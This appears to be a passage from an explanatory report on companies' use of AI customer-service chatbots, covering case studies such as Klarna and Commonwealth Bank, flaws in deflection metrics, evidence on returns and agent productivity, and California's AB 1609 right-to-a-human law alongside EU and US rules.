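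Klarna reported that its headcount at the end of 2025 was 49% lower than three years earlier, and Siemiatkowski expects it to fall further, from over 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030. He says nobody at Klarna lost their job to the assistant, because the company cut back on outsourcing and didn't replace people who left. CX Dive, however, reports that Klarna laid workers off. Agents at an outsourcing firm could have lost their work without appearing in Klarna's own count.

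In November 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users a new AI assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. By then, Klarna had come to see more value in human agents, but it still wanted to automate most of its customer service.

Siemiatkowski says Klarna returned to human agents because cutting costs had lowered quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't deal with complicated questions. These complaints are about performance, so a better chatbot might resolve them. Siemiatkowski also suggests that people prefer human service, comparing it to handmade goods, which people came to value more once machines made most things. But Klarna maintains that satisfaction never dropped after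 the assistant arrived, so its return to human agents may be as much a bet on premium service as a response to unhappy customers.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank (CBA) reversed its decision to cut jobs for different reasons. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot, which sorted incoming calls, had reduced them by 2,000 a week.

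Even if that figure was right, it was a weak case for cutting 45 jobs. Assuming a 38-hour week, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours, so each of the 2,000 calls would have needed about 51 minutes of an employee's time. The bank may have expected the bot to take on more calls later, or to free up staff in other ways.

Employees disputed the figure too. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, managers offering overtime, and team leaders answering the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and told Information Age that its assessment had been wrong. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased and that its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised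 to staff. Employees could stay, move to another role or leave with a payout.

Union pressure and a bad forecast together explain this reversal. The union forced the bank to defend its numbers, and the bank couldn't. Without the dispute, it might have continued and paid for more overtime. Customers' preferences may have contributed if callers refused to deal with the bot, but neither side said so. The case is often listed alongside Klarna's, but it is poor evidence that customers want a human.

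### A failed drive-through and a cut that stayed

McDonald's ended its use of AI more completely than either company. Ivanova reports that McDonald's tested an automated system for drive-through orders for three years and then dropped it. The system had tried to add bacon to an ice cream and had given one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Poor performance is enough to explain the decision, since errors like these would bother even customers who like ordering from a machine.

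In September 2025, four months after Klarna changed course, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of people to other departments. Benioff presented the cut as a success and announced no plan to rehire. However, Salesforce sells customer-management software to other companies, including the same kind of AI agents, so it has a strong interest in appearing not to need the people it cut. Its customers are also mostly businesses with technical questions, and they may care less about sympathy than someone disputing a bill.

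### How giving up can count as success

Companies often judge a chatbot by its deflection rate, the share of contacts that never reach a human agent. Containment is a similar measure for conversations that begin and end with the chatbot. Both count customers who gave up as well as customers whose problems the chatbot solved. For example, if a phone company charges a customer $40 twice and she closes the chat window in frustration, the company records a success even though it hasn't refunded her.

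Suppose 1,000 customers contact a phone company's chatbot and 600 never reach an agent that day. Of those 600, the chatbot solved the problem for 350, another 150 gave up, and 100 phoned the following week. The deflection rate is 60%, but the chatbot solved the problem for only 35% of customers.

The same error makes the company overstate its savings. If a conversation with an agent costs $5, the company will record a saving of $3,000 (600 × $5). But the 100 customers who phoned later still needed an agent, which reduces the saving to $2,500. If 10 of the 150 who gave up also cancel contracts that would each have earned the company $250, the saving disappears, even before the company pays for the chatbot.

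A company can also raise its deflection rate by making its chatbot worse at transferring people to human agents, or by hiding its phone number. Mitchell notes that service teams overemphasize such measures, and that customers' experiences suffer when a better score becomes the goal. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group told CX Dive that the real test is whether customers got what they needed with less effort.

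Klarna's 25% fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that problems were solved than a deflection rate would be, because customers with unsolved problems often write again. But some give up instead, and a company can tell them apart from satisfied customers only by asking or by checking whether they received the refund they wanted.

### Does the AI pay for itself?

From January to April 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. In customer service, 24% showed a positive financial return from AI. CX Dive reports this result as a share of projects, from a Gartner analysis of 432 uses of AI in customer service. About a quarter made money, another quarter lost money, 11% broke even, and in 42% of cases the leaders didn't know the return.

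"Only a quarter pay off" is too pessimistic a summary because many projects' results are unknown. Among projects with known results, about four in ten made money (24 / 58). The projects with unknown results could have done better or worse than that. Some leaders can't calculate a return because they don't know what they spent. Across all departments, 11% of organisations didn't know what their function's AI had cost in 2025. Others may know only their deflection rate, which doesn't measure how much of the saving was real.

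Customer service doesn't seem unusually bad at getting a return from AI. An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, described by Ivanova, found that one in four AI projects of all kinds had delivered the expected return. A poor return may also have nothing to do with customers disliking chatbots, since the software may be expensive or the questions too varied for it to handle.

Many companies invest without a clear problem to solve. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 91% were under pressure from senior executives to adopt AI. CX Dive reports that more than three-quarters of service leaders planned to spend more on AI in 2026, and that 56% expected their bonuses or other incentives to depend on AI's results. Managers in that position have little reason to replace a deflection rate that makes AI look successful with a more accurate measure.

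The staff cuts that many executives expect are not widespread either. About a quarter of the service organisations in Gartner's analysis had reduced their headcount, and about a quarter had increased it. More than 80% of the organisations in the October survey planned to give their human agents more responsibilities. As chatbots take the simple questions, agents are left with the difficult ones and with customers a chatbot has already failed to help.

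### AI that helps the agent

Companies can also give AI to human agents instead of customers. The best-known study of this, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, was first published as a working paper in 2023 and covered 5,179 agents who provided technical support by chat for a large software company. As in the Taobao trial, an assistant built on a language model suggested replies to the agents.

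The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour (15% in the version published in 2025). Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

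The researchers favour the explanation that the assistant learned from the conversations of the company's best agents and passed their habits on to newcomers. This would also explain why the best agents, who already wrote that way, gained so little. At Taobao, too, the gains went mainly to the weaker agents.

Customers wrote more positive messages to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager about a quarter less often, but the scores they gave the company in surveys hardly changed. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised experiment because the company decided which teams got the assistant first. The researchers did check that the two groups had been performing similarly before.

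An assistant for agents appeals to companies because every conversation still has an agent in it, so customers get the human they say they want and deflection is no longer an issue. The savings are smaller than those Klarna and Salesforce claimed. If agents resolve 14% more problems per hour, a company can handle the same number with about 12% fewer agents (1 / 1.14 = 0.88). Some agents can therefore lose their jobs because of an assistant too, though in this study agents who had it were less likely to quit.

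## California's right to a human agent and similar laws

From 1 January 2027, large companies can still use customer service chatbots in California, but they will have to let customers get past them to reach a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026. He said he wanted people to spend less time "running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

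According to a California Legislature analysis, food delivery platforms already had to let customers contact a person, and had to connect them promptly if an automated system answered first. AB 1609 extends a similar duty to most large companies and adds time limits.

### What the law requires

The law applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). It protects people whose account address is in California. It covers these companies whether or not they use chatbots, so one that keeps callers on hold for an hour before a human agent answers also has to change.

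Services count only if customers pay for them. The definition also leaves out "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with a paid upgrade. That clearly excludes people on the free tier of a music service, and it might also exclude paying subscribers, depending on how a court reads it.

During its regular business hours, a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent on every channel it uses for customer service. A chatbot or phone menu that responds to commonly understood requests, such as a customer typing "agent", is enough. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. The title of PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) refers only to the first option, but a company can choose to call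 customers back the next business day instead.

Once an agent has answered, the company must try not to keep the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total. Companies that sell online and have a customer service phone line must show the number clearly on their website, so they can no longer raise their deflection rate by hiding it. Companies without a phone line don't have to set one up, and the 15-minute rule doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.

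A company may not claim that its chatbot is human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the company must also state clearly that the chatbot is artificial. The law doesn't specify when in the conversation the company must do this, which matters because customers on the sales calls reacted much less badly when they learned late that the caller was a chatbot.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. Failing 100 customers could cost a company $995,000 (5,000 + 99 × 10,000) if each customer counted as a separate violation, but at most $5,000 if a badly designed phone menu counted as a single violation. The smaller penalty would be negligible for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

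Proving a violation may also be difficult. A company has made a good-faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A company with a sensible staffing plan can therefore miss the 15-minute deadline on a busy afternoon without breaking the law. Unforeseen circumstances and emergencies, including computer outages, also excuse a company.

### One refund request under the new rules

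The customer whose phone company charged her $40 twice may get nothing from this law. It exempts telecommunications services that are subject to the state utility regulator's own service rules and comply with them, and it treats water services the same way. Suppose instead that the duplicate charge came from a furniture chain with $2 billion in revenue. (The chain and the times below are invented.)

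Suppose a customer describes a problem to the chatbot on a chain's website, which is called Jamie and writes like a person. The chain must make clear that Jamie is not a person. If she types "agent" at 2:05 on a Tuesday afternoon, the chain must either connect her to a person by 2:20 or offer her an appointment by the same time on Wednesday. The company chooses which, so she can't insist on talking to someone that day.

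Say an agent joins at 2:20. He puts her on hold for 14 minutes while he looks for the charge, then transfers her to the billing team, where she waits another 14 minutes. The billing agent then puts her on hold for 14 minutes to consult a manager. She has now waited 57 minutes (15 + 3 × 14), and the chain has stayed within every limit. She has a right to ask a person for her $40, but the chain doesn't have to refund it.

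If she had written at nine in the evening, after the chain's customer service had closed, the right wouldn't have applied until the next morning. A request on Friday afternoon could lead to an appointment on Monday if the chain was closed at weekends. If the chain ignored her, she couldn't sue under this law. She could only complain to a public prosecutor and hope that others had too.

The agent can be an employee, a contractor or another representative, and can work in any country. The law doesn't prohibit the agent from sending replies that a language model wrote, as the agents at Taobao did.

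Even so, the law could make people more willing to try a chatbot. Kagan and colleagues found that people are reluctant to use a channel that may only pass them on to another queue. Suppose the chatbot takes 3 minutes, the wait for an agent is 40 minutes and the agent needs 5. A customer whom the chatbot fails spends 48 minutes. If the wait falls to 15 minutes, she spends 23. The right to a human therefore makes the chatbot less risky to try, but also easier to skip.

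### From five minutes to fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026 with a much stricter standard. *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, a press release from his office, promised a live representative within five minutes of a request. Lawmakers then loosened nearly every part of it:

| | March version | April version | Law as signed |
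|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach an agent | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, with good-faith effort | 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, with good-faith effort |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Who chooses between now and later | No appointment option | The customer | The company |
| Phone line | Online businesses must offer one | Only publish the number, if there is one | Only publish the number, if there is one |
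| Highest penalty | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern of violations | $10,000 per violation | $5,000 for the first, $10,000 for each later one |

The change in who chooses how and when a customer reaches an agent probably matters more than the extra ten minutes, which got most of the attention. Under the April version, a customer could wait for an agent or book a time that suited her, and could pick text, email or phone. The final law lets a company send everyone to a callback the next day, which is almost no use to someone whose flight leaves tonight.

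District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include customer service staff, proposed and promoted the bill as its sponsor. It argued that customers get stuck in loops of scripted answers, and that failing to reach a person can put their health or job at risk. It also warned that unregulated chatbots would displace workers. Nearly all the other supporters that CalMatters lists are unions too, and the opponents are mostly associations of banks, insurers, technology companies and travel firms. As with the commercial polls, both sides' claims about what customers want fit their own interests. The union may still be right about the loops, since many customers complain about them too.

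The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) raised the same worry about jobs. It cited a 2025 paper by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft as evidence that customer service jobs are among those AI is most likely to automate. But judging by its title, the paper measures how applicable AI is to each occupation. AI can be very applicable to a job without eliminating it, as was the case for most of the support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

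The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. In April, CalChamber (2026) called the five-minute version "vastly infeasible and onerous". It argued that time limits would make agents rush, causing mistakes and stress and putting customers' data at risk. It also objected that no state had ever required online platforms to offer phone support and that the bill covered free services. The Assembly committee replied that the "good faith effort" added that month had made compliance much easier. Lawmakers also dropped the phone requirement and limited the bill to paid services. The Chamber still opposed the bill in June, when CalChamber (2026) described the requirements as "significantly onerous" and predicted higher costs for consumers.

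Agents who have to answer the next caller within 15 minutes may rush difficult cases, which would lower the quality that customers wanted from a human. But a company can avoid this by hiring more agents or booking appointments, so the Chamber's complaint is mostly about cost. Neither side offered much evidence of how much the law adds to prices.

InternetWorks, an association of online companies, made a different objection, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all users, so companies would replace chatbots with static help pages. This argument doesn't apply to the final law, under which a large company has the same duties with or without a chatbot. Removing the chatbot would save the company no money and would leave more customers asking for agents.

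The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, accepted that customers find it hard to reach a person. But its March comment to lawmakers, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), criticised the five-minute deadline and the ten-minute cap on holds as too rigid, and identified gaps in enforcement that would undermine the bill's goals. Lawmakers addressed the complaint about rigidity, but probably made enforcement harder, because a prosecutor can measure five minutes but has to argue about good faith.

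The Assembly approved the final version by 58 votes to 18 and the Senate by 29 to 9.

### The surveys that lawmakers cited

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis begins by stating that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them", but its evidence is weaker than that. It cites, for example, a finding by the pollster Data for Progress that 70% of Americans find it frustrating to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff. Such systems can be old menus with no AI. In Gartner's 2026 survey, half of customers said that generative AI made their interactions easier.

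The committee also cites a survey of 594 consumers by Ori Faran's company, which Faran described in a 2024 Forbes column. Unlike in most polls, choosing the human meant waiting, and 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes and 16% would wait 11 minutes or more. These must be separate groups, since more people are in the second, and together they make up about 23% of all respondents (0.81 × 0.28). Most respondents would apparently wait between one and five minutes for a person, but no longer.

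That supports Zbur's original five minutes better than the final fifteen. Only about 13% of respondents (0.81 × 0.16) said they would wait 11 minutes or longer, so a company could obey the law and still have most of the people who asked for an agent go back to the chatbot or give up. However, people with a real dispute over money might be more patient than survey respondents.

The Assembly committee relied on a white paper by Ipsos, a polling company, in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human, 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem, 77% found chatbots frustrating, and 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. The committee dates the paper to 2024 in its text and to April 2025 in a footnote, while the file's web address contains the date September 2023. If the oldest date is right, respondents were mostly describing scripted chatbots, and the committee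 used their answers to justify regulating systems built on language models.

The case for the law doesn't depend on this, because people also wanted access to a human in newer surveys. Gartner's 2026 figure was 87%, almost the same as Ipsos's. But the percentages don't measure how much customers value the right. None of the surveys the committees cited asked whether people would accept higher prices for it, which is the trade-off the Chamber predicted.

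The surveys offer little support for a ban on chatbots. Ipsos concluded only that a human should be available to customers who ask for one. Gartner's 64% from 2023 is the poll result closest to support for a ban, but those respondents weren't asked whether the government should forbid companies to use AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also explained that the bill doesn't prohibit chatbots and only requires companies to provide access to a human agent.

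### Laws on telling people they are talking to a chatbot

Since 2018, California has had a disclosure law that prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A prosecutor has to show that the company intended to deceive. AB 1609 removes that condition for large companies' customer service, where customers may mistake a chatbot for a person even if nobody intended it. A broader bill, AB 410, would have required disclosure before any interaction with a bot, but it stalled in a Senate committee in 2025.

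The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, and the duty was due to apply from August 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. In California, a company must disclose this only if customers are likely to be misled. If a chat window is labelled "Support", some customers will take it for a person and others for a program. The EU rule clearly requires a notice in that case because it isn't obvious that they are talking to an AI, but a Californian company might argue that a reasonable person wouldn't be misled.

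Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot costs companies less than providing human agents, but it also helps customers less. A customer who learns this knows why she is frustrated, but can't do anything about it if she has no other way to contact the company. AB 1609 is more useful than a disclosure law because it gives customers both the information and an alternative to the chatbot.

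### Europe: a right for some purchases

European consumers have no general right to a human when a company's chatbot answers them. The European Commission identified this gap when it reviewed its consumer laws, according to Inside Privacy. Companies must provide contact details such as a phone number and an email address, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that consumers must be able to contact them quickly and effectively. Inside Privacy concludes that a chatbot therefore can't be the only channel. But consumers who call may still not reach a human, because a voice chatbot may answer.

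Financial services are the main exception. EU directives on consumer credit and on financial contracts sold at a distance entitle people to human intervention when a company uses automated tools such as chatbots. Ireland introduced such rules for financial products in July 2026. Wilson's headline, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, makes the change sound general, and the Irish radio station Newstalk introduced it as a right for "shoppers". The rules won't help a shopper who was charged twice for a sofa, though they might help one who took out a loan to buy it.

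Finance is a reasonable place to begin because the amounts are larger than in most purchases, the products are harder to understand, and SurveyMonkey's respondents most wanted a human for disputes about money. EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human review of decisions made solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. This right would cover a program that rejects a mortgage, but probably not a chatbot that refuses a $40 refund.

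On 11 November 2026, the Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which lawyers had seen as an opportunity to close the gap. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which introduces the proposal, lists its subjects as manipulative design, influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, practices that push people to spend more, addictive design, price marketing and fairness in contracts. The list doesn't include a right to human contact, although it ends with unspecified "horizontal measures". The Commission also proposed a companion directive that amends the law containing the rules on contact details.

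The proposal could still affect chatbots indirectly. Its Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour, and it would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A company that keeps redirecting refund requests until people give up might fall under that rule, depending on how regulators interpreted it. Californian customers, by contrast, can point to a specific duty.

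The penalties would be much heavier than California's. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or $30 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after coming into force.

Spain passed its own customer service law, Law 10/2025, without waiting for an EU-wide rule. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, four days before the Californian law takes effect.

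### The federal bill in the United States

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two US senators introduced in 2025, would go further than California in one respect. It would require agents to disclose immediately where they are and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. Congress hasn't passed it, and the California Senate committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

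The bill combines two preferences that customer service research treats separately, one for a person over a machine and one for an agent in the customer's own country. A skilled agent in Manila would satisfy a customer who just wants someone who understands her problem to solve it. The requirement for an American call centre makes more sense as protection for American jobs. A union sponsored California's law, but the law gives no preference to local agents, so it does more for customers who want a human than for the union's members.

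### Patients and people in crisis

Zbur listed health care among the services for which failing to reach a person can have serious consequences. Yet the law exempts hospitals, including their communications about appointments, billing, insurance and financial help. A patient disputing a hospital bill therefore has no right to a human agent under AB 1609, unlike a customer disputing the price of a sofa. The June version at first exempted only nonprofit hospitals, but lawmakers extended the exemption to hospitals in general later that month.

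The exemption for hospitals doesn't cover large health insurers or pharmacy chains. Two associations of life and health insurers opposed the bill. Businesses subject to a state regulation on pharmacists' duty to advise patients may return a call within one business hour instead of connecting the caller within 15 minutes.

California has also passed a law for medical providers, AB 1979, according to IT之家's *美国加州新规* (2026), a Chinese report based on the San Francisco Chronicle's coverage. Providers that use AI chatbots must tell patients so and explain how to reach a human provider. The report mentions no time limit. The law addresses what most Americans say they want from their doctors, but telling patients how to reach a person doesn't guarantee that they will get an answer.

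These laws barely apply to crisis support. AB 1609 covers paid services from companies with very large revenues, and crisis lines are mostly free services run by charities. It doesn't extend to people who confide in ChatGPT either, because its chatbot rules apply only to chatbots that companies use to sell or support their products. California's law on companion chatbots requires a referral to a crisis service but doesn't guarantee that anyone there will answer.

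People therefore have the weakest legal right to a human in a crisis, when they most strongly prefer one. Extending the 15-minute rule to crisis lines wouldn't solve this. A furniture chain can hire more agents to meet the deadline, but a charity that depends on volunteers may have nobody else to put on the phones. Lifeline Australia couldn't answer some callers because it had too few people, a shortage that legislators can reduce with funding.
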